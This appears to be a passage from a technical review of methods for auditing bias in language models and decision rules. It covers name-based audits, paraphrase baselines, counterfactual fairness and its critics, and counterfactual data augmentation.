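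Whether the class signal is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to know. If employers reject Black applicants partly because they assume that Black people are poor, that assumption is one way racial discrimination works, and a test that removes it would understate the discrimination. A researcher who wants to know how employers treat Black and white applicants of the same perceived class needs names that match on class. Crabtree and colleagues point out that even then, isolating race assumes that perceiving someone's race does not change the class one perceives. Some philosophers go further and argue that class is part of what race is.

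Matching names on one characteristic can weaken the signal of another. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) describes an audit that used first names of similar popularity, including Claire and Kiara, so that familiarity would not explain the results. But in the birth records that Gaddis used, Black mothers were not the largest group who chose Kiara. Adding surnames common among Black Americans helped strengthen the audit's signal of race. Employers who miss that signal, however, will treat the two applicants alike, which pulls the measured gap toward zero. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names, and ratings of 336 of them on 26 other characteristics, to make such choices easier.

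Swapping one name for another can signal a change in both race and class to one language model but only a change in race to another. Morla and colleagues asked four models about the names in their benchmark, and all four identified the intended race every time. However, one model rated 93 percent of the Black names as lower in status, while another rated none of them that way.

A model that associates a name with a class may still not use that association when making decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. Yet it gave otherwise identical candidates practically the same scores, as did four other models. Results for the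 remaining three were less precise and showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. The study also included rare surnames with no elite association, to check whether models were responding to how unusual a name was. Qwen 3.7 Max scored candidates about 3 points lower with an elite or common surname than with no surname, and 6 points lower with a rare one. Anyone comparing only named candidates with anonymous ones would have mistaken the effect of showing any surname for an effect of class.

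### When cues disagree

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different cues to the same group lead an auditor to the same conclusion. They used three models and 14.8 million prompts. In each prompt, a user asks whether to seek medical care, what salary to request, or whether the way they were treated was illegal. The right answer never depends on the user's race or sex.

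The researchers conveyed the user's identity through a first name, a label such as "Black male", or earlier chatbot conversations by someone from the group, placed before the question. For race, they also rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They then measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question, and correlated those changes across cues.

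The kind of cue used to convey race affected the answers more than the race itself. On average, the correlation was 0.98 between Black and white users with the same kind of cue, but 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group. Separate lists of names for the same group produced almost identical patterns, with a correlation of 0.99. Names and labels correlated at 0.84, and dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49.

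This made conclusions about bias unstable. The study tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for sex. A single-cue audit would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the gap in 32 percent of cases for race and 23 percent for sex. The majority is not necessarily right, and it may be weighted towards names because the study used three lists of them.

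The disagreement arises partly because some cues convey race much more strongly than others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify users as Black, white or unknown, it recognised Black users 99 percent of the time from a label, 9 to 36 percent from a name, and less than 2 percent from past conversations. Morla and colleagues' models recognised the race associated with every name, but those researchers asked about the names directly. A model may be able to associate a name with a race without assuming that a user with that name is of that race.

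Cues also change the prompt's reading level. Past conversations raised it, dialect lowered it, and it predicted the answers in all nine combinations. One model, OLMo 2, never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect shifted its answers more than those of either other model. The model may have been responding to the wording without inferring race. People who write in that dialect would still get different advice, so the finding matters even if it doesn't show that the model treats people differently because they are Black. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also weakened by using standard English for the white version instead of a dialect associated with white speakers.

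Labels can also make a model look less biased than it is. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that invited a stereotyped answer but gave too little information to support one. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer when someone was called Muslim or named Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when the person was described as praying five times a day. Across the models with publicly downloadable weights, such descriptions produced more than six times as much bias as labels. Descriptions also add information beyond the demographic attribute, so the researchers discarded questions to which a description was directly relevant. For instance, they would not ask who walks faster if the description used someone's walking to signal old age.

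### The noise floor

Language models change some of their answers after almost any rewording. A system's noise floor is how often this happens when nothing relevant has changed, and a raw count of changed answers means little without it.

Yang and colleagues used 919 medical exam questions from MedQA, excluding those in which the patient's sex mattered clinically. Swapping the patient's sex changed a small DeepSeek model's answers 14.9 percent of the time. Paraphrasing part of the question changed them 14.1 percent of the time, and the difference was well within chance. A larger DeepSeek model changed its answers less often, 7.4 percent of the time after the swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant, so the larger model did respond to the patient's sex, but the effect was much smaller than 7.4 percent.

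Their method has three steps:

1. Make a matched paraphrase. The researchers counted the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the demographic edit changed, then had a language model reword the original by about the same amount. In one case the edit changed a single token out of 58, so the paraphrase changed only "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense". The matching is necessary because heavier rewording changes more answers. On one question, the rate rose from 6 percent when paraphrases altered 5 percent of the tokens to 14 percent when they altered 60 percent.
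2. Measure how far each edit moves the model's probabilities. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95 to 85 percent, the answer stays the same, and a count of changed answers misses the shift. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.
3. Compare the two edits case by case. For each case, subtract the divergence that the paraphrase caused from the divergence that the demographic edit caused, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

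If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after an edit, and M is their average, the divergence in the second step is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. For the fall from 95 to 85 percent, it comes to about 0.02. In the third step, if Δ is the difference between the two divergences for a case, the test statistic is the mean of Δ divided by its standard error, s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of Δ and N the number of cases. Comparing the edits within each case removes variation that comes from some cases being more sensitive than others.

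Yang and colleagues used this method to re-examine an earlier finding that a patient's sex and writing style affect models' advice on medical triage. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five measures. Only five were significant after correction, all involving the smaller model and an edit that added exclamations and words like "really". None of the five involved the patient's sex. The study had only 100 cases, so it could have missed a small effect.

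Repeating the same prompt varies the results less than paraphrasing it does. In the triage study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model differed from the original by more than repeated runs did, but 12 of those 14 did not stand out when compared with paraphrases. The two tests differ in other respects too, but an auditor who only repeats prompts will probably mistake some general sensitivity to wording for bias.

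The paraphrase test can also miss real bias because it measures how often answers change, but not in which direction. Imagine 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Paraphrasing changes 140 of them, 70 in each direction. Swapping the names changes 149, of which 100 go from yes to no and 49 from no to yes. The rates of change are similar, at 14.0 and 14.9 percent, but the name swap shows that one group gets 51 fewer acceptances than the other.

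Yang and colleagues found a gender bias by testing whether predictions shifted consistently in one direction. They had two models classify the subjects of 4,472 short biographies as professors or nurses, then swapped the gendered words. Changing the words from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, enough to turn a 50 percent probability into 38 percent. But the swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because its probabilities for most biographies were already close to 0 or 100 percent.

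Another of their null results should be read with caution for the same reason. They tested two Llama models on 70 decision scenarios from an earlier study of discrimination. In the larger model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.0. The answers did not change significantly more than they did under paraphrasing in any of the 14 demographic comparisons. But those tests compared only the size of the changes, so they cannot distinguish a consistent shift in one group's favour from paraphrases that raise some scores and lower others.

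A directional test needs a paraphrase baseline too, because rewording can also shift answers in one direction. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, an early language model, they found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups and in 18 of 28 comparisons between a case and its paraphrase. However, a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning of a case, which would raise the baseline and make real effects harder to detect.

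### Format, order and recognition

Some results depend on how the auditor asks the question. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using profiles from Morla and colleagues' benchmark and names from Elder and Hayes's database. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four.

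Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons, which covered Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in each field and format, was significant after correction.

When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models one application under four names, each suggesting a different race, the models ranked all four equally every time. Shown the same request in a separate session and asked its purpose, they picked a fairness test from a list every time, and described one in their own words 89 percent of the time. They also gave equal ranks whenever four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. The ties may therefore simply mean that the applications were equally good, rather than that the models were hiding a preference. In either case, such an obvious test cannot measure a preference.

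Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by asking the models to rank groups of four applications that differed in quality. Across the groups, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. When the models described the requests in their own words, they called only 2 percent of them fairness tests. When they chose a description from a list, they called 70 percent fairness tests. But they also chose that description for 74 percent of similar requests in which race did not vary, so the list seems to have suggested the answer.

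In the disguised test, the application listed first gained about a tenth of a rank, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too imprecise to show which effect is larger, but an auditor who always listed the white name first could easily mistake an order effect for racial bias.

### Why larger audits can find small gaps

Gao and colleagues' much larger hiring audit found small but significant gaps in favour of Black names in seven models. This conflicts less with Vohra and Ravikiran's results than it seems, because their original hiring ranking could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.22 standard deviations. Adding 12,000 more ranked applications lowered that limit to 0.07, which is still above the gap of about 0.05 that Kline and colleagues found among human employers.

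Correcting for 36 comparisons also makes small gaps harder to establish. In lending, the models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher on the five-point scale, about three times the standard error. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 400 comparisons, but the most extreme of 36 results has to be rarer than one in 720 to count as significant on its own. Hiring ratings leaned the same way. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, leaned towards Black names in both audits, but only the larger audit found a significant gap.

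A likely reason for the results on yes-or-no hiring decisions is that Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 résumés. Perhaps none was close enough to a model's threshold for a slight preference to change the decision. Gao and colleagues' far larger set of profiles probably included many more borderline cases. Averaging five models can also hide differences between them. A lack of sensitivity does not explain the results, because Vohra and Ravikiran could have detected an average gap of half a percentage point.

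A larger sample makes a small gap easier to detect, but it does not separate race from whatever else the names convey. If the Black names in an audit are also less familiar, more data will not show whether race or familiarity caused the gap.

### What a sound audit controls for

An auditor should first check that the system reads the cue as intended. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) had the audited models classify its names by race, and all of them did so correctly. The study still treats its results as responses to everything the names convey, including class. An auditor can vary class separately if it matters to the question. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test of how models treat company founders that paired each kind of name with both elite and less prestigious universities. Even an auditor who uses several names per group needs a different kind of cue to find out whether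 a result depends on using names at all. The auditor should report the results for each cue separately, because averaging them would hide any disagreement.

The audit also needs comparisons in which no gap should appear, such as repeated runs, paraphrases matched in size, and copies that differ in an irrelevant detail. For example, Vedula and colleagues replaced their demographic descriptions with statements like "Person A has a blue pen". A test with a known bias shows what the audit can detect. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

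Researchers can help separate bias from the effects of the test itself by balancing the order of applicants, using more than one format, and checking that every group gets equally good applications, both overall and in each part of the data. Vohra and Ravikiran found an apparent penalty of 0.32 points against Black applicants when they reworded their instructions. They traced it to a scheduling error that had given Black names weaker résumés, and the penalty nearly disappeared when they compared names on the same résumés.

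An audit of a model that a company runs on its own servers can go out of date if the company changes the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* describes a design with 216 combinations of characteristics, each run 25 times, so a full round takes 5,400 requests per model. An auditor can repeat a test of that size whenever the model changes.

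## Counterfactual fairness as a property of a decision rule

A matched pair tests only the direct effect of group membership and misses any effect that comes through the rest of the file. Kusner and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness. It requires a decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if the protected attribute, and everything it causes, had been different.

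### The definition

In the notation that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) used in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, a rule is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every person, every output y and every value a′. The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual value, and a′ is any other value it could take.
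- X is everything else on record about the person, and x is what the record shows.
- Ŷ is the rule's output, either a prediction or a decision, and y is any value the output could take.
- Ŷ(a′) is the output after an intervention that sets A to a′ and recomputes everything A affects. Ŷ(a) is the output with A at its actual value.
- P is a probability. It is needed because the record may be consistent with several values of U, the background factors that A does not affect.

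The evidence after the vertical bar is the same on both sides because it describes the actual person, and the abduction step infers U from it.

The condition must hold for each person's record, so it is stricter than a ban on average effects. A rule that harmed half the population because of their group and helped the other half by the same amount could have an average effect of zero, but it would not be counterfactually fair.

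### Flipping a field and propagating a change

Suppose the admissions office from the earlier example no longer adds four points for group membership. An applicant's score is X = 60 + 10A + U, where A is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged one. The office admits anyone who scores at least 70. An applicant from the disadvantaged group scored 65, so her U is 5, and she would have scored 75 in the advantaged group.

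If a tester changes only the group recorded on her file, the office still rejects her, because its rule doesn't use that field. The rule passes the test but isn't counterfactually fair. Had she actually belonged to the other group, she would have scored 75, and the office would have admitted her.

A rule based on U is fair, because group membership does not affect U. The office cannot observe U, but under this model it can calculate U as X − 60 − 10A. If it admits applicants whose U is at least 5, the cut-off on the recorded score is 65 for the disadvantaged group and 75 for the advantaged group.

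| Rule | Actual file (A = 0, X = 65) | Only the field flipped (A = 1, X = 65) | Change propagated (A = 1, X = 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 70 | reject | reject | admit |
| U of at least 5 | admit | reject | admit |

The flip test gives the wrong result for both rules by this standard. The first rule passes, and the second fails because it has to use the applicant's group to remove that group's effect on the score. Many people would call the second rule discriminatory because it treats applicants with equal scores differently.

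Kusner and colleagues make the same point with an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that knows only the car's colour will overcharge that group. In a linear version of the model, an insurer that also uses race can separate the two reasons for owning a red car, and its predictions are counterfactually fair. But using race does not guarantee fairness. If heavier policing in a neighbourhood leads to more arrests, and race affects where people live, an ordinary regression of arrests on race and neighbourhood produces unfair predictions.

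They also used the method to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 US law students. They first predicted each student's college grades and entrance exam score from race and sex. Their model then used only the part those predictions left unexplained, which plays the role of U. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex.

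Propagating the change is not always appropriate. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that someone might want to know how a school would treat the same applicant if her sex had been different when she applied. Her grades and exam score already existed by then, so the right test is to change only the sex field.

### Allowing some routes and forbidding others

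The original form of counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of the attribute, which can be too strict. *SPARC* (2024) gives the example of diseases that occur mostly in one sex, where a useful prediction should depend on the patient's sex. The original criterion would also count the admissions in the Berkeley model described earlier as unfair, even though the whole gap in admission rates arose because women and men applied to different departments.

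Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) applies the requirement only to causal routes regarded as unfair. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along those routes only. The Berkeley admissions decisions meet this requirement if the route through choice of department is acceptable. Which routes are acceptable is a moral and legal question that cannot be answered from the causal model.

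To see how the calculation works, suppose that the ten-point advantage in the worked example has two sources. Better schools add five points to an applicant's academic preparation, and coaching adds five more to the score without improving preparation. If M is preparation, then:

- M = 60 + 5A + U
- X = M + 5A

The rejected applicant has M = 65 and X = 65. Suppose the office considers preparation a fair basis for admission, but doesn't want coaching or group membership itself to count. The imagined applicant has the advantaged group's label and coaching but her own preparation, so M stays at 65 and X rises to 70. The original cut-off would admit this imagined applicant, so it fails this test too. A fair rule would subtract five points from advantaged applicants' scores instead of ten, which recovers M.

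*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) writes the average unfair effect as E[Y(1, 0; ρ) − Y(0)], where ρ is the set of unfair routes and Y(1, 0; ρ) is the outcome when variables along those routes behave as if A were 1 and all others behave as if A were 0. If the score is the outcome and coaching is the unfair route, the effect is five points. An engineer can train a model to predict as accurately as possible while keeping this effect at zero or below a chosen limit.

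### From the attribute to its proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, offer a way to avoid judging every route separately. On what they call the sceptical view, any influence of the attribute is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is one that may acceptably depend on the attribute, such as choice of department. On the benevolent view, any influence is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name or home language.

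The second view lets an analyst intervene on the proxy instead of the attribute. This avoids having to say what it would mean to change someone's race, and it is also what a correspondence audit does when it changes a name. A rule with output R shows no proxy discrimination if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P, where "do" marks an intervention.

Suppose a lender considers postcode a proxy for race, and living in a certain postcode lowers a person's credit score by 20 points. Removing the postcode from the lender's data would not remove this effect, because the credit score already includes it. The lender needs to know the postcode to add the 20 points back. This criterion still permits race to lower the score in other ways, such as through wages.

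The lender also has to estimate the 20 points correctly. If race affects both where people live and what they earn, the raw gap between postcodes might be 30 points, and adding back 30 would overcorrect. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that the average score of people who live in an area generally differs from the average if people were made to live there.

They also prove that no statistical criterion based only on the data can, in general, determine whether an attribute influences a prediction through an unacceptable route. Their proof constructs two causal models that generate exactly the same data, although all of the attribute's influence on the best prediction passes through the resolving variable in only one of them.

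### A model that data cannot fully check

The same problem is more severe for counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

The worked example assumed that U would be the same number in either group, so that everyone would gain exactly ten points. Suppose instead that each applicant has two background factors, one that applies in the disadvantaged group and one in the advantaged group. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and their correlation is r. If r is 1, this is the original model. Nobody's score is observed in both groups, so no data can reveal r.

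The applicant who scored 65 has an expected score in the advantaged group of 75 if r is 1, 72.5 if r is 0.5, and 70 if r is 0. The rule with cut-offs of 65 and 75 admits her in her actual group. In the advantaged group, it would admit her if r is 1, but her chance of admission would be 39 percent if r is 0.5 and 31 percent if r is 0. The rule is therefore fair under the first model and unfair under the other two, although all three fit the data equally well.

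In some cases, there may be no useful decision rule that is counterfactually fair. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college that sees only applicants' race and test score. They assume that changing an applicant's race could, with some probability, turn any score into any other, and prove that a counterfactually fair college must then admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score.

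Fairness requires the chance of admission for the applicants with the highest chance to equal the average chance of their possible counterparts in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that highest chance. By the same requirement, everyone in the first group must have it too. This argument does not apply to a constant ten-point shift, because each score then has only one counterpart in the other group. Nilforoshan and colleagues doubt that race affects real test scores so uniformly.

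"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences" (Nilforoshan et al., 2022) simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that valued graduation and diversity. Under either counterfactual fairness or a path-specific version of it, the college ended up admitting applicants by lottery. Other policies would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

Silva, who helped write the original paper, replies to this kind of criticism in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). In his view, the criterion restricts what information a prediction may use, and an institution can pursue diversity or other goals when it turns predictions into decisions. This is a reasonable defence of the criterion for predicting grades, but it does not help a college that wants its final admissions decisions to be counterfactually fair.

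### Selection into the data

Analysts usually assume that U has the same distribution in every group. Fawkes and colleagues point out that this assumption gives the data ignorability, a property normally found only in randomized trials. In the law school data, it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and scores would have looked just like those of the women who applied. It also assumes that all those men would still have gone to college and taken the entrance exam. That would have been clearly false in the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education.

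The worked example shows how selection causes errors. Suppose that the ten-point shift is real and U has a standard deviation of 10, but only people who score at least 60 apply. A disadvantaged person then needs a U of at least 0 to apply, while an advantaged person needs only −10. Disadvantaged applicants are therefore stronger on average, apart from the effect of group. The average scores among applicants are 68.0 and 72.9, a gap of 4.9 points instead of 10. An analyst who attributes this whole gap to group will calculate that the applicant with 65 would have scored 69.9 in the advantaged group, just below the cut-off of 70, and will wrongly conclude that her group made no difference.

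Fawkes and colleagues derive a condition that can sometimes reveal the problem. If ignorability holds in the general population and still holds after selection, then being female must multiply everyone's chance of entering the data by the same factor. In Adult, a widely used set of US census records, that factor would be 0.475, so no group of women with the same characteristics could have more than a 47.5 percent chance of inclusion. But the data set includes everyone in the census sample who worked and earned above a small minimum, so women who met those conditions were certain to be included. Therefore, no model that makes the usual assumptions can give the right counterfactuals for Adult, and published path-specific analyses of the data rely on those assumptions.

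The formal argument covers sex at birth, which is close to random in the general population. Fawkes and colleagues did not extend it to race, because a child's race is correlated with family wealth, education and neighbourhood. Ignorability is therefore doubtful for race even without selection.

They also describe a law school applicant whose disability halves the time she can study. She must be exceptional to have earned good enough grades to apply, yet a standard model would predict that she would have been an average applicant without the disability. Silva answers that a counterfactually fair rule can recognise her ability. If two applicants have the same grades, the one with the disability would have done better without it, so a rule that considers both her actual and her imagined grades will rank her at least as high as the other. He is right about the definition, but meeting it doesn't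 fix a model fitted to selected data. In the worked example, such a model would credit the disadvantaged applicant with 4.9 extra points when she deserved 10.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a rule to produce the same distribution of outputs in every group, for example by admitting the same share of applicants from each. It needs no causal model, and critics consider it crude. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness, though more sophisticated, amounts to demographic parity.

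The first argument is that counterfactual fairness implies parity. Background factors have the same distribution in every group, and a fair rule's output depends only on those factors, so its outputs must also have the same distribution in every group. In the worked example without selection, a cut-off of 70 admits 16 percent of the disadvantaged group and 50 percent of the advantaged group. The fair rule, which requires a U of at least 5, admits 31 percent of each group.

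For the converse, they start with any rule that satisfies parity and define the background factor as that rule's output. Parity guarantees that this factor is independent of group membership. A second rule returns the factor. Changing someone's group doesn't change the factor, so the second rule is counterfactually fair, and it makes the same decisions as the original.

Silva accepts the first argument only for the simplest models. A fair rule may use anything the attribute doesn't cause, including things correlated with it. In the Broward County example, race was correlated with age but did not cause it, so a rule based on age alone would be counterfactually fair with respect to race even if it flagged one racial group more often. Selection can also make a counterfactually fair rule violate parity. If only people who score at least 60 apply, the rule that requires a U of at least 5 admits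 62 percent of disadvantaged applicants and 37 percent of advantaged ones. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, truly fair predictors are guaranteed to satisfy parity only if ignorability still holds after selection.

Silva rejects the converse entirely. His counterexample resembles the one with two correlated background factors. The cut-offs of 65 and 75 admit 31 percent of each group whatever the correlation, so parity always holds, but the rule is counterfactually fair only if the correlation is 1. He says Rosenblatt and Witter mistake a quantity they constructed for a real cause of people's scores.

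In an extreme case, an office admits the top 31 percent of one group and the bottom 31 percent of the other. This rule satisfies parity, and it also counts as counterfactually fair under Rosenblatt and Witter's construction, because being admitted becomes the background factor. But under the model of how scores actually arise, almost everyone the office admits would have been rejected had they belonged to the other group.

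Rosenblatt and Witter say that they are free to choose their causal model, and they acknowledge a result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed. So they have shown only that a given parity rule is counterfactually fair under some model. Counterfactual fairness is supposed to use a model of how the attribute really affects people, so Silva is right that the two criteria differ.

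Rosenblatt and Witter have a stronger case about how researchers use the criterion. Fawkes and colleagues prove that any predictor that is fair under a standard model satisfies parity in the data, and argue that if the model is wrong, the predictor may achieve only parity. Rosenblatt and Witter compared three counterfactual methods with two simple ones that rescale predictions within each group without changing the order of people in it. The simple methods did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objects that one of the three counterfactual methods only left out race and sex, an approach Kusner and colleagues had specifically argued against.

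*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the Berkeley model if there are no hidden common causes. Auditors can then use a valid test of parity to test counterfactual fairness, because unequal admission rates are enough to show that counterfactual fairness fails.

### Checking a rule without knowing the true model

Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023), in *Simulating counterfactuals*, developed a way to test a credit-scoring program without access to its inner workings or to real customers' data. Their algorithm applies Pearl's three steps to simulated people who match a given profile, then compares the program's outputs. It requires every equation in the causal model, but analysts rarely know the true equations, so Karvanen and colleagues suggest testing the program under several reasonable models. A program that fails under any of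 them is not fair in general, and one that passes under all of them could still fail under an untested model.

One version of counterfactual fairness holds fixed the characteristics that directly affect the outcome. In a test of a hiring program, changing an applicant's sex could also change her first name but not her education, which affects how well she would do the job.

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, need less information. Their logical rules check whether one record is a valid counterfactual version of another, using only a diagram of which variables affect which. The rules discard all characteristics that the protected attribute affects rather than recalculating them. In their example, a program gives a married man with an income of 65,000 and five years' experience a 60 percent chance of getting a loan. They change his marital status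 to divorced and remove his income and experience, which marriage may have influenced. The program still gives 60 percent, so it passes the test.

The method avoids unverifiable equations but loses information about the individual. In the admissions example, it would discard the score, which is the only evidence that the applicant's U was 5. It could show how the office treats an advantaged applicant with no score on file, but not whether the office would have admitted this applicant with the 75 she would have earned.

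## Adding swapped examples to training data

Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model that analysts can rarely check. Engineers who train language models usually try a simpler method called counterfactual data augmentation. They add copies of training examples with the demographic terms swapped, so that the model is less likely to rely on those terms.

### How swapping changes what a model learns

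A language model learns to predict words from the words around them. Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences like "The doctor said he was late", 90 with "he" and 10 with "she". A model that always guesses "he" will be right 90 percent of the time, so training rewards it for associating doctors with men. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, observed this in two kinds of model, whose gender bias grew as their errors fell during training.

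An engineer can rebalance the 100 sentences in several ways.

| Corpus | "He" | "She" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Original plus a swapped copy of every sentence | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Every sentence swapped with probability ½ | about 50 | about 50 | 100 |
| Only "he" sentences swapped, with probability ½ | about 45 | about 55 | 100 |

Duplication balances the pronouns exactly, but it produces unnatural text. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that almost every word then occurs an even number of times and that the vocabulary is too small for a corpus of that length. They propose counterfactual data substitution, which swaps the gendered words in each document with probability ½ and keeps only one version. If each of the 100 sentences is its own document, between 40 and 60 of them will have "he" about 95 percent of the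 time.

The last row shows a one-sided swap, which changes only the more common group's sentences. Here it changes 45 of the 90, slightly more than the 40 needed for an even split.

### Word lists, names and grammar

Lu and colleagues gave the method its name. For each training example with input x and correct output y, they added the pair (c(x), y), where c swaps the gendered words. The correct output stays the same, so the model learns to give both versions the same answer.

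They tested the method on programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person. They measured bias as the average difference between how strongly a program linked an occupation to "he" and to "she". Swapped data reduced bias by 66 percent in one program and 68 percent in another, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar method in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. The programs they tested scored an average of 21.1 points higher when a pronoun matched the stereotype for an occupation. Swapped data removed that gap when combined with a technique that strips gender from the numerical representations of words.

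These early methods relied on lists of word pairs, some of them poor. The list that Lu and colleagues used pairs "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", so a program that follows it would change "the governor of Texas" to "the matron of Texas". Names caused a bigger problem, because swapping "queen" for "king" in a sentence about Queen Elizabeth produces nonsense. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried a version that left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person. In a language model, this version reduced bias by 46 percent, compared with 85 percent for the version that swapped those words too.

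Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that, because of the exemption, a sentence that calls a man named Tom a powerful executive appears unchanged in the copy, so the model is trained on the stereotype twice. If 30 of the 90 "he" sentences in the doctor example name the doctor and none of the "she" sentences do, the corpus has 130 sentences with "he" and 70 with "she" after duplication.

They addressed this by swapping names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired them by how common and how gender-specific they were. Matching on frequency alone might replace Taylor, which both sexes use, with John, while matching on gender alone might replace every James with Sybil, a rare name that would then appear mostly in sentences originally about men. In tests of stereotyped word associations, the version that swapped names left an average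 effect size of 0.95, compared with 1.39 for the best version that didn't.

English needs few other changes because its adjectives and articles have no gender. In Spanish, turning "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) into a sentence about a woman changes four words: "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a program that does this in four steps:

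1. Analyse the grammar of the sentence.
2. Change the gender of one noun.
3. Work out which other words must now change to agree with it.
4. Write those words in their new forms.

The program got 90 percent of word forms right in Spanish and 87 percent in Hebrew, not counting the noun itself. But many of those words needed no change, and it made only about 74 percent of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and 62 percent in Hebrew. Training on its output still reduced stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average across four languages.

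### Rewriters trained on human edits

Swapping words from a list can change "black" whether it describes a person or a car. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), Qian, Ross and colleagues therefore asked 524 crowdworkers to rewrite short passages. Each passage came with a marked word and a new attribute, such as "man" or "Asian", that the rewrite had to fit. The resulting dataset, PANDA, contains 98,583 rewrites. About 70 percent change gender, and the rest are split almost evenly between race and age.

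The researchers used PANDA to train a model that makes such edits automatically. It can handle sentences that simpler programs get wrong, such as one that a program turned into "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". They then rewrote the training data of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. The share of tests that found a significant stereotyped association fell from 60 percent for RoBERTa to 37 percent for FairBERTa. The rewriting did not measurably reduce average performance on six language tasks, which was 84.65 for FairBERTa and 84.29 for RoBERTa.

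Other measures of bias gave different results. CrowS-Pairs tests how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one, and the ideal score is 50. For race, RoBERTa scored 53.9 and FairBERTa did worse, at 57.6.

Qian and colleagues also rewrote the smaller datasets used to fine-tune a model for a particular task. RoBERTa then changed its answer on 3.2 percent of test items when the demographic terms changed, down from 4.7 percent. The same rewriter produced both the training edits and the test edits, so the model may have become less sensitive to patterns in that rewriter's edits rather than to demographic terms in general. The figures also include answers that would have changed after any rewording.

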